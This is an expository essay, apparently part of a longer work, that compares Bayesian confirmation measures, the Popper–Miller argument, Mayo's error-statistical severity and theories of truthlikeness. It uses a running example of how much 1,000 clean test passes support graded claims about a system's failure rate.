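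The likelihood ratio measures how sharply the record discriminates between the claim and its denial. It is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds on the claim. If "at most 1 in 1,000" is false, the rate must be 1 in 100, which makes 1,000 straight passes nearly impossible. But if "never fails" is false, the rate may be 1 in 10,000, and a clean record would be expected anyway. The average probability of the record when "never fails" is false is 0.324, so the ratio for that claim is only 3.1. Another 1,000 passes would multiply its odds by just 1.4, because the first 1,000 have already almost ruled out the 1 in 100 rate, which was the easiest alternative to refute.

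All three measures have had defenders. The ratio suits "likelihoodists", who compare hypotheses by how probable each makes the evidence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some consensus that it faces compelling objections as a measure of incremental confirmation. Hawthorne and Fitelson report that Fitelson found strong reasons to prefer the likelihood ratio. Other philosophers think the measures capture different and complementary kinds of support.

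After 1,000 passes, the choice of measure matters a good deal, because only the ratio measure ranks "never fails" first. After 100,000 passes, the difference measure also ranks it first, with scores of 0.900, 0.700 and 0.400 from the boldest claim to the most modest. A probabilist who uses the difference measure can then agree with Popper that the long record gave more support to the bold claim, while denying that the bold claim is more probable. The likelihood ratio in this example is still highest for the most modest claim.

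All these measures can explain why varied tests support a claim more than repetitive ones do. The encyclopedia's example is the claim that all mammals carry a certain gene. Finding the gene in tigers and elephants supports this claim more than finding it in tigers and lions, because such different species were less likely to share it. Likewise, if "never fails" is true, the system is certain to pass any set of tests, so passing the set it was least likely to pass beforehand supports the claim most.

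### Support for a claim may not reach its consequences

Hempel proposed that evidence for a claim is also evidence for whatever the claim entails, a principle philosophers call the *special consequence condition*. Firmness satisfies this condition because a claim's consequences are at least as probable as the claim. Increases in probability can violate it, since evidence can make a claim more probable without making its consequences more probable.

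Suppose a supplier writes braking software for cars and for lorries, and probably had time to debug only one version properly. An assessor gives a probability of 0.1 to both versions being fault-free, 0.4 to only the car version, 0.4 to only the lorry version and 0.1 to neither. An exhaustive analysis then establishes that the car version is fault-free. The probability that both are fault-free doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. If both are fault-free, then the lorry version is, yet the probability that the lorry version is fault-free falls from 0.5 to 0.2. It falls because the analysis rules out the case where only the lorry version is fault-free, which made up 0.4 of the original 0.5.

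Both claims end up at 0.2, so the modest claim is still no less probable than the strong one, although their probabilities changed differently. In the encyclopedia's version, a company reports higher revenue. This supports the hypothesis that its whole industry is growing, but it may count against the hypothesis that a competitor is growing, since the company could have taken the competitor's customers.

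Popper noticed that evidence can support a combination of two statements without supporting either. If someone tosses two fair coins and learns only that they match, the probability of two heads rises from 1/4 to 1/2, while the probability of heads on each coin stays at 1/2.

A clean record cannot cause such a reversal among upper limits on a single failure rate. A clean record is more probable when the rate is lower, so it raises the probability of every such limit. The danger arises when someone widens a claim to cover more conditions. For example, a developer may correctly report that tests on cars raised the probability of "fault-free in all vehicles", but a lorry operator may be badly mistaken to take this as good news about lorries.

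Philosophers wanted the special consequence condition partly because it guarantees that evidence for a general law is also evidence about the next case. But together with the natural rule that evidence for a claim is evidence against its denial, the condition implies that no evidence can confirm two incompatible claims. When antibiotics fail to cure an infection, however, the failure seems to support several competing viral diagnoses at once. Similarly, the 1,000 passes raise both the probability that the failure rate is zero and the probability that it is exactly 1 in 10,000, which cannot both be true. Anyone who counts both increases as support has to give up the condition.

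### Adding untested content to a tested claim

A maker can strengthen a claim by adding something nobody tested. Suppose the 1,000 trials looked for one kind of failure and the maker cites them for the claim "never fails in this way and never reveals a customer's data". On the simplest account of confirmation, a claim gains support whenever it entails the evidence. If "never fails in this way" entails a clean record, so does that claim combined with any other. The longer claim therefore gains support just as the original does, which is known as the problem of *irrelevant conjunction*.

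Probabilists cannot avoid it entirely, because the record does raise the probability of the longer claim. They can show that it raises it less. Fitelson (2002), in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction*, did so for an added statement X that is probabilistically independent of the claim h, of the evidence and of their combination. Hawthorne and Fitelson later found that a weaker assumption was enough: if h is true, X makes no difference to the probability of the evidence. The evidence then multiplies the probability of "h and X" by the same factor as that of h, which gives

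difference for "h and X" = P(X|h) × difference for h

Suppose that, if "never fails" is true, there is a 0.5 chance that the system also keeps all customer data secret. The probability of the longer claim, that the system does both, then rises from 0.05 to 0.128. This gain of 0.078 is half the gain for "never fails", and the likelihood ratio is 2.8 instead of 3.1. The ratio measure gives both claims 2.56, so the untested addition does not lower the score, which is why Popper rejected it as a measure of corroboration.

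The longer claim becomes more probable only because part of it was tested. If data protection is unrelated to the failures in the trials, the probability that it is good doesn't change. But Hawthorne and Fitelson's weaker assumption also covers cases where the two are connected, for example because a careful maker tends to avoid such failures and protect data well. A clean record may then be indirect evidence of good data protection. A maker who relies on this should argue for the connection explicitly, since adding one claim to the other doesn't establish that they are connected.

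*Irrelevant Conjunction* (Crupi and Tentori, 2010) extended the problem to claims that the evidence counts against. Under the same formula, adding an irrelevant statement shrinks losses as well as gains, which is awkward because a maker could soften a bad result by claiming more. If the system fails once in 1,000 trials, the probability of "at most 1 in 10,000" falls from 0.3 to 0.141, a loss of 0.159. Adding an irrelevant statement with a probability of 0.5 cuts the loss to 0.080.

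The encyclopedia cites their paper as an argument for another measure, which divides a loss of probability by the claim's prior probability, and a gain by the prior probability that the claim is false. The loss is 0.53 on this measure, with or without the addition. A gain is the share of the original doubt that the evidence removed. After 1,000 passes, it is 17% for "never fails", 60% for "at most 1 in 10,000" and over 99.9% for "at most 1 in 1,000". The likelihood ratio ranks the three claims in the same order.

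### The Popper–Miller argument

Popper also argued that raising a probability does not amount to learning from experience. If two hypotheses both make the evidence certain, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The 1,000 passes therefore raise the probability of "passes these tests and fails ever after" by the same factor as that of "never fails". Popper called this result "shattering", and *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) concludes from it that probability theory cannot support general laws over their anti-inductive rivals. But the result shows only that a clean record cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that both guaranteed it. Any preference between them has to come from their priors or from different evidence. Popper's own measure of corroboration has the same limitation.

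Popper and Miller (1983) tried to establish the result named in their title, *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*. They measured support by the difference between posterior and prior, and split a hypothesis h into two statements, "h or e" and "h or not e", which together are equivalent to h. If e is true, "h or not e" is true only if h is, and if e is false, "h or e" is true only if h is.

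Let h be the claim that the system never fails, and e the claim that it passes all 1,000 tests. A system that never fails must pass the tests, so "h or e" is true exactly when the system passes them. Passing raises the probability of "h or e" from 0.391 to 1, a gain of 0.609. It lowers the probability of "h or not e", the claim that the system either never fails or fails at least one test, from 0.709 to 0.256, a loss of 0.453. The two changes add up to a gain of 0.156, which is the support the tests give to h.

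Learning e always lowers the probability of "h or not e", unless e was already certain or proves h. The statement is false only when e is true and h is false. Before the tests, the probability of that combination is P(e) × (1 − P(h|e)), here 0.391 × 0.744, or 0.291. Once e is known, it rises to 1 − P(h|e), or 0.744.

Popper and Miller treated "h or not e" as the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, because e entails the other part, "h or e". The evidence always lowers the probability of the part that goes beyond it, so in their view evidence never supports anything beyond itself. They wrote that "all probabilistic support is purely deductive".

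Critics have mostly accepted the mathematics but rejected this reading of "h or not e". *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, on the website Intellectual Mathematics, explains that most of what a hypothesis says beyond the evidence follows only from the evidence and "h or not e" together, not from either alone. In the running example, "never fails" implies the forecast that the next 1,000 uses will be clean. The forecast does not follow from the test record, nor from "either never fails or fails a test", since a system that fails a test may also fail later. It therefore goes beyond the evidence, and its probability rises from 0.391 to 0.778.

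In 1987 Popper and Miller conceded the facts in examples like this, but replied that evidence never raises a statement's probability unless the two share some logical content. As the essay points out, this is true but is a different theorem. It does not show that "h or not e" contains everything the hypothesis adds. They also challenged their critics to find a better way to isolate the added content, and some tried. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) argues that this challenge begs the question. If the support for two parts has to add up to the support for the whole, and the part that follows from the evidence gets more support than the whole, then by simple algebra the support for the other part is negative.

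The same essay attributes the puzzle to the failure of the special consequence condition. "Never fails" entails "either never fails or fails a test", yet the evidence makes the first claim more probable and the second less probable. As in the lorry example, the entailed claim could also be true in another way, in this case if the system failed a test. The assessor had thought this 61% likely, and the clean record ruled it out.

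Isaac Levi objected that statements which are equivalent given the evidence should get the same support from it. Many statements are equivalent to "never fails" given a clean record. They all have a posterior of 0.256, but their priors can lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.709, so their changes in probability range from a gain of 0.156 to a loss of 0.453. Popper and Miller chose the weakest of these statements, which has the largest loss. Levi's requirement is also one of the conditions that lead to firmness as the measure of support, and by that measure none of these statements gets less support than "never fails".

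Other critics objected to the use of "h or e". The philosopher Donald Gillies, who defended the argument, held that the gain in "h or e" is purely deductive support. Townsend (1989), in *Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument*, pointed out the absurd consequence that even a refuted hypothesis would receive such support. If all 1,000 tests are clean, the claim "the system will fail its first test" is false, but "it will fail its first test or pass all 1,000" gains 0.604 in probability. Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, distinguished support that is deductive in nature from support for a statement that the evidence happens to entail, and argued that Popper and Miller had shown only the latter.

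The objections seem to refute the claim that probabilistic support is never inductive. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, nevertheless think there is good reason to doubt that probability solves the problem of induction. They also worry that a false claim can have a high posterior probability. Such a claim may cover many possibilities, none of which the evidence has completely refuted, and their small probabilities can add up to a large one.

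Their alternative uses no priors and does not add possibilities up. A record's fit to a failure rate is its probability at that rate divided by its probability at the rate that makes it most probable. A rate's degree of possibility is the probability, if that rate is the true one, of getting a record that fits it no better than the actual record does. After 1,000 passes this is 1 for a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 0.37 for 1 in 1,000 and 0.00004 for 1 in 100. The support for a claim is 1 minus the highest degree of possibility among the rates it excludes. "Never fails" gets no support, "at most 1 in 10,000" gets 0.63 and "at most 1 in 1,000" gets 0.99996. This measure is not a probability, but a weaker claim still never gets less support than a stronger one, because it excludes fewer rates.

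## The error-statistical position: the same passes test a stronger claim less severely

Error statisticians also do without a prior probability for the claim. They ask how likely the tests were to turn out worse if the claim was false, rather than how believable the claim is. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, illustrate this with a student who scores very high on a hard exam. If hardly anyone could score that high without having mastered most of the material, her score is good evidence that she has. The same score on an easy exam would be little evidence of mastery.

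### The severity requirement

On this view, a claim passes a severe test when the result agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well if the claim were false. This probability is the severity, written SEV. It depends on the test, the result and the claim inferred, so a single result can test one claim severely and another hardly at all.

Mayo and Spanos use the requirement against people who read too much into a negative result. Suppose a laboratory tests whether the average lead concentration in a population's blood is above 12. It takes 100 measurements, whose average has a standard error of 0.2, and will report an increase only if that average is above 12.4. The measurements average 12.3, so the laboratory reports no increase. A "Ms Rosy" concludes that the population average is at most 12.1. But if it were 12.1, the measurements would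 average more than 12.3 only 16% of the time, so her claim has a severity of 0.16. The more modest claim that the population average is at most 13 has a severity of 0.9997 on the same data.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman gave a similar warning in the 1950s. He thought it "a little rash" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed because a test had failed to reject it, unless the test had a high probability of detecting a departure that mattered. That probability, the test's power, is fixed before anyone sees the data. Mayo and Spanos calculate severity from the actual result, so a better result gives a claim more support. For the claim "at most 12.2", the laboratory's test has a power of only 0.17, but an average reading of 11.8 would give the claim a severity of 0.977.

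### The severity of a clean record

A clean record agrees with any claim of the form "the failure rate is at most x", and a record with one or more failures agrees with it less well. If the claim is false, the true rate θ is above x, and the probability of at least one failure in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − θ)^n. This probability rises with θ, so among the rates that would make the claim false it is lowest right at the limit. Evaluating it there, as Mayo and Spanos do in their own examples, gives

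SEV(rate at most x) = 1 − (1 − x)^n

| Claim | Severity after 1,000 passes | Passes needed for a severity of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 0.99996 | 299 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 0.632 | 2,995 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 0.095 | 29,956 |
| Never fails | 0 | No number is enough |

The stronger the claim, the less severely the same passes test it. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses, or slightly more often, would probably have passed all 1,000 trials, so passing them does little to rule out such a system. "Never fails" would be false even if the system failed only once in a billion uses, and the trials would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of exposing that. This chance approaches zero as the failure rate does, so any number of passes tests "never fails" with zero severity. Those who think there can be other grounds for believing a program fault-free dispute this conclusion.

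These figures are calculated without the running example's assumption that only four failure rates are possible. Under that assumption, "at most 1 in 1,000" could be false only if the rate were 1 in 100, and its severity would be 0.99996 instead of 0.632. An error statistician would want a reason for excluding the rates in between.

Adding an untested part to a claim can also reduce its severity to zero. Suppose the maker claims that the system "fails at most once in 1,000 uses and never reveals a customer's data", but the trials did not check for data leaks. A system that leaks data and has no other fault would make this claim false and still pass every trial. The whole claim therefore has a severity of zero, whereas on the measures of incremental confirmation it gets some support from the part that was tested.

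### What a stronger claim costs

The last column of the table comes from setting the severity to 0.95. Then (1 − x)^n = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − x). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small, the tester needs about 3/x passes.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n operations without one, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, if n is more than 30. Limits set this way are too low at most 5% of the time. After 1,000 passes, the limit is 3 in 1,000. For short runs, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. After 10 passes it gives 26%, while the rule of three gives 30%.

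A claim that is ten times as strong thus needs ten times as many passes. Raising the severity for the same claim from 0.95 to 0.99 takes only about 50% more passes. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995 to reach a severity of 0.95 for "at most 1 in 1,000".

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining these limits makes the result too pessimistic. Suppose a tester runs three separate series of 1,000 trials, each looking for a different kind of failure, and finds none. Adding the three limits of 3 in 1,000 gives a limit of 9 in 1,000 for the total failure rate. But if the three rates added up to 3 in 1,000, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures in any series, so the 95% limit for the total is 3 in 1,000.

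A fixed standard such as 0.95 has another drawback when the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. The severity of "at most 1 in 1,000" then never converges, because the number of failures keeps moving above and below the number expected at that rate. According to *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, severity converges only if the threshold for accepting a claim changes with the number of trials.

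### What Mayo takes from Popper

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, credits Popper with the idea of severity but thinks he never worked it out adequately. When a system has passed every test, his severity formula ranks the claim "never fails" highest, whereas Mayo's severity depends on what would have happened if the claim were false. She calls a hypothesis risky only in relation to a test, not in itself. If the system fails so rarely that the tests would almost certainly miss the failures, "never fails" runs little risk in those tests, even though a single failure would refute it.

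This changes which claim a good result supports. Popper thought that a bold theory like Einstein's gained corroboration as a whole by surviving a test it could easily have failed. Mayo assigns severity separately to each inference drawn from the result. She treats the eclipse tests of Einstein's theory of gravitation as testing whether the sun bends starlight by more than 0.87 seconds of arc, the value Newton's theory gives. A high reading is evidence of a larger deflection, but physicists still had to rule out, one by one, other explanations that would have saved Newton's theory. They had no stringent estimate of the deflection until they could use radio observations of quasars in the 1960s. In her view, only limited aspects of a theory have passed severe tests at any stage.

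Mayo and Spanos apply the same restraint to negative results. In their view, failing to reject a hypothesis of no effect may corroborate the claim that any effect is smaller than some stated size, but it does not corroborate the hypothesis itself in Popper's sense. From a clean record, we would therefore infer an upper limit on the failure rate instead of a rate of zero.

Mayo and Spanos also disagree with Popper about whether past tests can justify relying on a hypothesis in the future. Popper held that corroboration reports only past performance and gives no warrant for such reliance. Mayo and Spanos count a test as good only if someone can show that it has low probabilities of error, and they acknowledge that showing this takes inductive reasoning.

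### The Bayesian account of severity

In *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (2022), van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers object that Mayo's requirement gives a hypothesis no credit for making specific, risky predictions. They think such credit made Popper's idea attractive. They measure evidence by the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. On their account, a test is severe if the competing hypotheses make predictions specific and different enough that the experimenter can expect a Bayes factor far from 1.

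They illustrate this with two imaginary treatments for post-traumatic stress. A vague hypothesis says that the first treatment succeeds less than half the time and the second more than half. A specific hypothesis puts the success rates at 20–30% and 70–80%. Twenty patients receive each treatment, and 5 recover on the first and 15 on the second. Compared with a model that allows any pair of success rates, the specific hypothesis has a Bayes factor of 16.5 and the vague one only 3.9. If the same proportions recover with only four patients on each treatment, the specific hypothesis still has a Bayes factor of 4.4, higher than the vague one has with 20. But the specific hypothesis's Bayes factor falls quickly towards zero when the results lie outside its narrow range.

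In this setting, the Bayes factor is the ratio measure again, posterior divided by prior. The same calculation works for a clean record if the wider model makes every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally probable beforehand. After 1,000 passes, the Bayes factor is 100 for "at most 1 in 100", 633 for "at most 1 in 1,000" and 953 for "at most 1 in 10,000". As the limit shrinks towards zero, it approaches 1,001, the value for "never fails". Stronger claims therefore get larger factors, which is the reverse of Mayo's order. The factors are so large because 1,000 passes had only a 1 in 1,001 chance under the uniform prior, but the ratio measure also gave this order with the running example's priors.

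Mayo agrees that Bayesians can redefine severity, but she denies that the result serves the same purpose. A Bayes factor doesn't depend on how the tester decided when to stop. Suppose a tester wants a severity of 0.95 for "at most 1 in 1,000". Any of three plans would work if chosen in advance: 2,995 trials with no failures, about 4,740 with at most one, or about 6,290 with at most two. If the true rate is just above 1 in 1,000, each plan has a 5% chance of giving a result that good. Now suppose the tester starts with the shortest plan and extends the test to the next plan's length whenever there are too many failures. The chance that one of the three succeeds is then about 9%, so two failures in 6,290 trials test the claim with a severity of about 0.91 instead of 0.95, although the Bayes factor is the same.

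Van Dongen and colleagues concede this. They think severity matters when designing an experiment and choosing hypotheses, but that the evidence afterwards depends only on the data. Many Bayesians would add that the tester's plans had no effect on how the system behaved. Mayo replies that the plans did affect how easily the tester could get a favourable record. She cites a standard example in which a researcher who is free to keep collecting data is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

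Her other main objection concerns the choice of competitor. After 1,000 passes, the Bayes factor for "never fails" against "fails once in 100 uses" is about 23,000, and on the scale that van Dongen and colleagues use, anything over 100 is extreme evidence. But a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have made the record almost as probable as a rate of zero, so a large Bayes factor against one competitor does not rule out the other ways the claim could be false. Van Dongen and colleagues require a low probability of misleading evidence if the *competitor* is true, whereas Mayo requires it if the claim is *false*. These requirements are equivalent only when the competitor covers every alternative to the claim.

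Van Dongen and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that Mayo pays too little attention to context. In one of Mayo's examples, a plant should discharge water at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 degrees would be an emergency. The average of 100 measurements is 152, with a standard error of 1, so the claim that the temperature is above 153 has a severity of 0.16. Van Dongen and colleagues point out that the severity would be the same if the normal temperature were 100, although the plant would then clearly need to act. Mayo answers that a reading 50 standard errors above normal would make her suspect the thermometer, and that inferring 153 from a reading of 152 means following a procedure that is wrong 84% of the time. She also separates the evidence from the decision about what to do next. That seems right here, since a plant manager may have good reason to act on a claim that the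 measurements have not established.

### Base rates

Another common objection is that severity ignores how often such claims are true. A warehouse might hold 1,000 control systems, one that never fails and 999 that fail slightly more often than once in 1,000 uses. An inspector picks one at random, and it passes 3,000 tests, which gives the claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses a severity of 0.95. But about 5% of the 999 systems that can fail, or 50 of them, would also pass. The chance that the inspector picked the one that never fails is therefore about 2%.

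The philosopher Colin Howson made this kind of objection in 1997 and called Mayo's account of classical statistical reasoning "demonstrably unsound". Peter Achinstein later gave the example of Isaac, a student with high test scores from a town where only one student in 1,000 is ready for college. Mayo replies in *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014) that this figure describes a student drawn at random from the town, and that it does not follow that Isaac himself has a 0.001 probability of being ready. She would also rather infer a degree of readiness than a yes or no.

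Her remark about degrees partly answers the warehouse example. The inferior systems only just miss the limit, and the weaker claim "at most 1 in 500", which is true of every system in the building, passes with a severity of 0.998. If the inferior systems failed once in 100 uses, practically none of them would get through 3,000 tests without failing, and the inspector could be almost certain that they had found the good one. A low base rate can outweigh a severe pass when the false claim is nearly true, or when good systems are far rarer than one in 1,000.

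Mayo's point about Isaac is less persuasive in the warehouse, because she accepts prior probabilities in special cases where the unknown quantity itself varies with a known frequency, as it does here. If a buyer takes every system that passes, about 98% of them will exceed the limit. It is still an open question whether that bears on how well the tests probed any one system. Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, rejects the comparison with medical screening that often accompanies the objection, because such examples lack the basic features of a proper frequentist test.

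The most recent review of the dispute, Dethier's *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (2025), does not fully support either side. Dethier finds that Howson misunderstood classical statistics, and that Achinstein's more refined argument depends on largely undefended assumptions about "what we care about" when evaluating hypotheses. But he does not find Mayo's arguments for her own position decisive either.

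### Agreement with a uniform prior

In one case, a probabilist gets almost the same numbers as an error statistician. Suppose every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally probable beforehand. After n passes, the probability density at each rate θ is proportional to (1 − θ)^n. Adding it up from 0 to x gives

P(rate at most x given n passes) = 1 − (1 − x)^(n + 1)

With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the probability that the rate is at or below a given limit equals the severity that claim would have after one more pass. For "at most 1 in 1,000" after 1,000 passes, the probability is 0.633 and the severity 0.632. "Never fails" has zero probability because the prior gives any single rate a probability of zero, and zero severity because the tests could have missed a sufficiently rare failure.

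An engineer who starts from a uniform prior can therefore read the rule of three as a statement about probability. Few engineers would choose that prior for a safety system, since it assigns a 50% chance that the system fails in more than half its uses. Matching severity exactly requires an even stranger prior, proportional to 1/(1 − θ), which puts unlimited weight on failure rates close to 1.

The uniform prior is also not the only neutral starting point. Another standard choice, due to Harold Jeffreys, gives extra weight to rates near 0 and near 1, which raises the probability of "at most 1 in 1,000" after 1,000 passes from 0.63 to about 0.84. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, note that supposedly uninformative priors can lead to conflicting conclusions about events that have not yet occurred, and recommend putting all the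 available information into the prior. The assessor in the running example had definite opinions, and gave "at most 1 in 10,000" a probability of 0.718 after 1,000 passes, compared with a severity of 0.095.

Mayo and Spanos warn against agreeing on numbers first and expecting agreement on philosophy to follow. A severity of 0.95 describes how the test would have behaved if the claim were false, and someone who reads it as a 95% probability that the claim is true has assumed a prior without defending it. Severity and probability also differ numerically when the tester can extend the trials. After two failures in 6,290 trials, a uniform prior gives the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 a probability of about 0.95 whatever the plan was, but the claim's severity falls to 0.91 if the tester would have stopped earlier with fewer failures.

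## The truthlikeness position: a strong claim can be false and still nearer the truth

The claim that a system never fails is false whether the system fails once in a million uses or every second time, but it is much closer to the truth in the first case. Neither the claim's probability nor its severity captures this difference. Truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, is closeness to the whole truth about a question, so one false claim can have more of it than another, and even more than a true claim with little content.

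A claim can be close to the truth and still be improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* points out that the complete truth goes further beyond the evidence than any other true statement. It is therefore the least probable true statement, even though no statement is closer to the truth.

### Why Popper wanted more than true and false

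Healy's *On Popper on Truth* recounts that in 1934 Popper thought his theory of science could do without the words "true" and "false" and refer only to which statements follow from which. By 1959 he no longer hesitated to use them, and in the 1960s he called science a search for truth.

Popper believed that past theories had nearly all turned out false and that present ones probably would too. If scientists seek the truth but only ever refute their theories, it is hard to say what progress they make. Popper answered that some false theories are nearer the truth than others, as Kepler's elliptical orbits are nearer than Copernicus's circles. A theory's degree of corroboration changes as scientists test it, but its distance from the truth stays the same, so tests can only provide evidence about that distance.

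In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper argued that surviving tests is evidence that a theory is nearer the truth. Suppose that testers fail to refute the stronger of two theories, or every result that refutes it also refutes its weaker predecessor. They then have reason to conjecture that the stronger theory has no more false consequences than the weaker one. If so, it must be nearer the truth, because it has more content. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (1)* calls this conclusion a "meta-hypothesis", which gains support when the stronger theory also makes correct predictions that its rival does not.

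Adolf Grünbaum criticised this argument in a 1976 paper, *Is the Method of Bold Conjectures and Attempted Refutations Justifiably the Method of Science?* The problem is the step from passed tests to the number of false consequences. A stronger theory has consequences that nobody has tested, and any of them may be false. Concluding from the tested ones that the rest are no worse is inductive reasoning, which Popper had ruled out. Popper could reply that he was only offering a conjecture, but he also thought there was a reason for it.

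With graded claims, the bold claim can have no more false consequences than the modest one only if the bold claim is true. "Never fails" entails "fails at most once in 1,000 uses", so any falsehood that follows from the modest claim also follows from the bold one. If the bold claim is false, it has at least one further false consequence, namely itself. Anyone who draws Popper's conclusion from 1,000 passes is therefore conjecturing that the system never fails, although a system that fails once in 10,000 uses would have had a 90% chance of the same record.

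### Popper's definition and the Tichý–Miller theorem

Popper proposed a precise definition of closeness to the truth around 1960 and published it in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). A claim's *truth content* is the set of true statements that follow from it, and its *falsity content* is the set of false ones. Claim A is at least as close to the truth as claim B if A has all of B's truth content and B has all of A's falsity content. A is closer if, in addition, A has a true consequence that B lacks or B has a false consequence that A lacks.

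This definition works well for true claims because they have no falsity content, so the stronger of two true claims is always closer to the truth. But in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that under it no false claim is closer to the truth than any other claim. John Harris published a similar result that year, and Oddie (1986) notes in *Popper on Truthlikeness* that Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted version in 1970 without publishing it.

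To see how the proof works in the running example, suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and compare two false claims: A, "never fails", and B, "fails exactly once in 100 uses". A has a true consequence that B lacks, "at most 1 in 1,000". But A also implies the falsehood "the rate is not 1 in 10,000". A therefore implies both together, "at most 1 in 1,000, but not 1 in 10,000", which is false. B does not imply this, because it would then also imply "at most 1 in 1,000". So A has a false consequence that B lacks, and the definition does not make A closer to the truth, even though A seems much closer.

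B has a true consequence that A lacks, so A cannot count as nearer the truth by having all of B's true consequences and fewer false ones. The false statement "the rate is 1 in 100" follows from B but not from A. B therefore also implies "if the rate is not 1 in 10,000, it is 1 in 100". This statement is true, because the rate is 1 in 10,000 and in logic an if-statement counts as true when its first part is false. It does not follow from A. A implies that the rate is not 1 in 10,000, so if A also implied the if-statement, it would have to imply that the rate is 1 in 100, which it does not.

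Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*, give the same argument for any two false claims. A false claim can't gain a true consequence without also gaining a false one, or lose a false consequence without also losing a true one. Nor can a false claim be closer to the truth than a true one under Popper's definition, since the true claim has no false consequences.

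Popper later recalled that he accepted the criticism within minutes of hearing it. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) calls his published response disappointing, because he said only that a precise definition was unnecessary. *Four Central Issues in Popper's Theory of Science* (Garcia-Duque, 2002) defends Popper, arguing that most criticisms misconstrue him, but it also modifies the concept of verisimilitude.

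Popper was tempted to drop falsity content and compare truth content alone. In the example, the strongest truth that follows from "never fails" is "at most 1 in 10,000", so on this account "never fails" is closer to the truth than the true claim "at most 1 in 1,000". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that no falsehood is closer to the truth than even a tautology on this account, but its definition implies that nearly every falsehood is.

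If closeness to the truth is measured by truth content, any false claim gets closer to the truth when someone makes it stronger. In the encyclopedia's example, "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" is closer than "there are nine planets". A maker who knew that "never fails" was false could bring it closer to the truth by this measure by adding any boast. Philosophers call this the child's play objection. It is decisive against using truth content as a standard for safety claims, because the standard would reward the kind of exaggeration it should discourage.

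### Three ways to repair the idea

Later philosophers have tried three ways to keep what was right in Popper's idea. These differ most over whether a strong false claim can be closer to the truth than a weak true one.

The *content approach* stays nearest to Popper, and makes closeness to the truth depend only on how much a claim rules out and whether it is true. Miller and Theo Kuipers compare the possibilities a claim allows with the actual one, and count each possibility wrongly allowed or wrongly excluded as an error. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, "never fails" has two errors, since it allows zero and excludes the true rate. "At most 1 in 1,000" also has two, and "at most 1 in 100" has three. Counting errors therefore ranks the strong false claim level with the first weak truth and ahead of the second. A stricter version ranks two claims only when all the errors of one are also errors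 of the other, so it doesn't rank "never fails" against either weak truth. Neither version considers how far a false claim is from the true rate. For example, "exactly 1 in 100" also has two errors, so counting errors ranks it level with "never fails".

Supporters of the *consequence approach*, including Gerhard Schurz, Paul Weingartner and Ken Gemes, weigh a claim's true consequences against its false ones, counting only the relevant ones. Suppose a car's software controls the brakes, steering, airbags and lights, and only the lights are faulty. One maker falsely claims that all four parts are sound, while another correctly claims only that the brakes are. A measure by Gustavo Cevolani, Vincenzo Crupi and Roberto Festa takes the number of true basic statements that follow from a claim, subtracts the number of false ones, and divides the result by the number of parts. The false claim scores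 (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5, and the true one scores 1/4, or 0.25, so the strong false claim is closer to the truth.

Without such counting, the consequence approach never ranks a falsehood above a truth, even when the truth is a tautology. Schurz and Weingartner answered this objection by giving weights to the relevant consequences and adding them up. Simple counting still gives "the brakes or the steering are sound" a score of zero, because the statement implies neither part separately. Cevolani and Festa (2018), in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, give credit for partial information instead. The statement is true in three of the four combinations for those two parts, and the brakes are sound in two of those three. Because that is more than half, the statement carries some information about the brakes, and likewise about the steering, so it scores 0.17 on their account.

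To their surprise, Cevolani and Festa found that their measure always ranks claims in the same order as a measure from the *likeness approach*, which Tichý and Risto Hilpinen started and Ilkka Niiniluoto and Graham Oddie developed. Its supporters judge how much each possibility resembles the actual one, then use the possibilities a claim allows to work out how close the claim is to the truth. Hilpinen considered only the allowed possibilities nearest to and furthest from the actual one, and his version still never ranks a false claim above a true one. Tichý and Oddie average the distances of all the allowed possibilities. Niiniluoto takes the average of the nearest possibility's distance and the sum of all the distances, which penalises a claim for every extra possibility it allows.

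These choices affect how graded claims compare. Suppose the four rates in the running example are equally spaced, likeness to the truth falls by a third with each step, and the true rate is again 1 in 10,000. On Tichý and Oddie's average, "never fails" scores 0.667 and "at most 1 in 1,000" scores 0.778, so the weaker, true claim is closer to the truth. On Niiniluoto's measure, the two claims are equally far from the truth.

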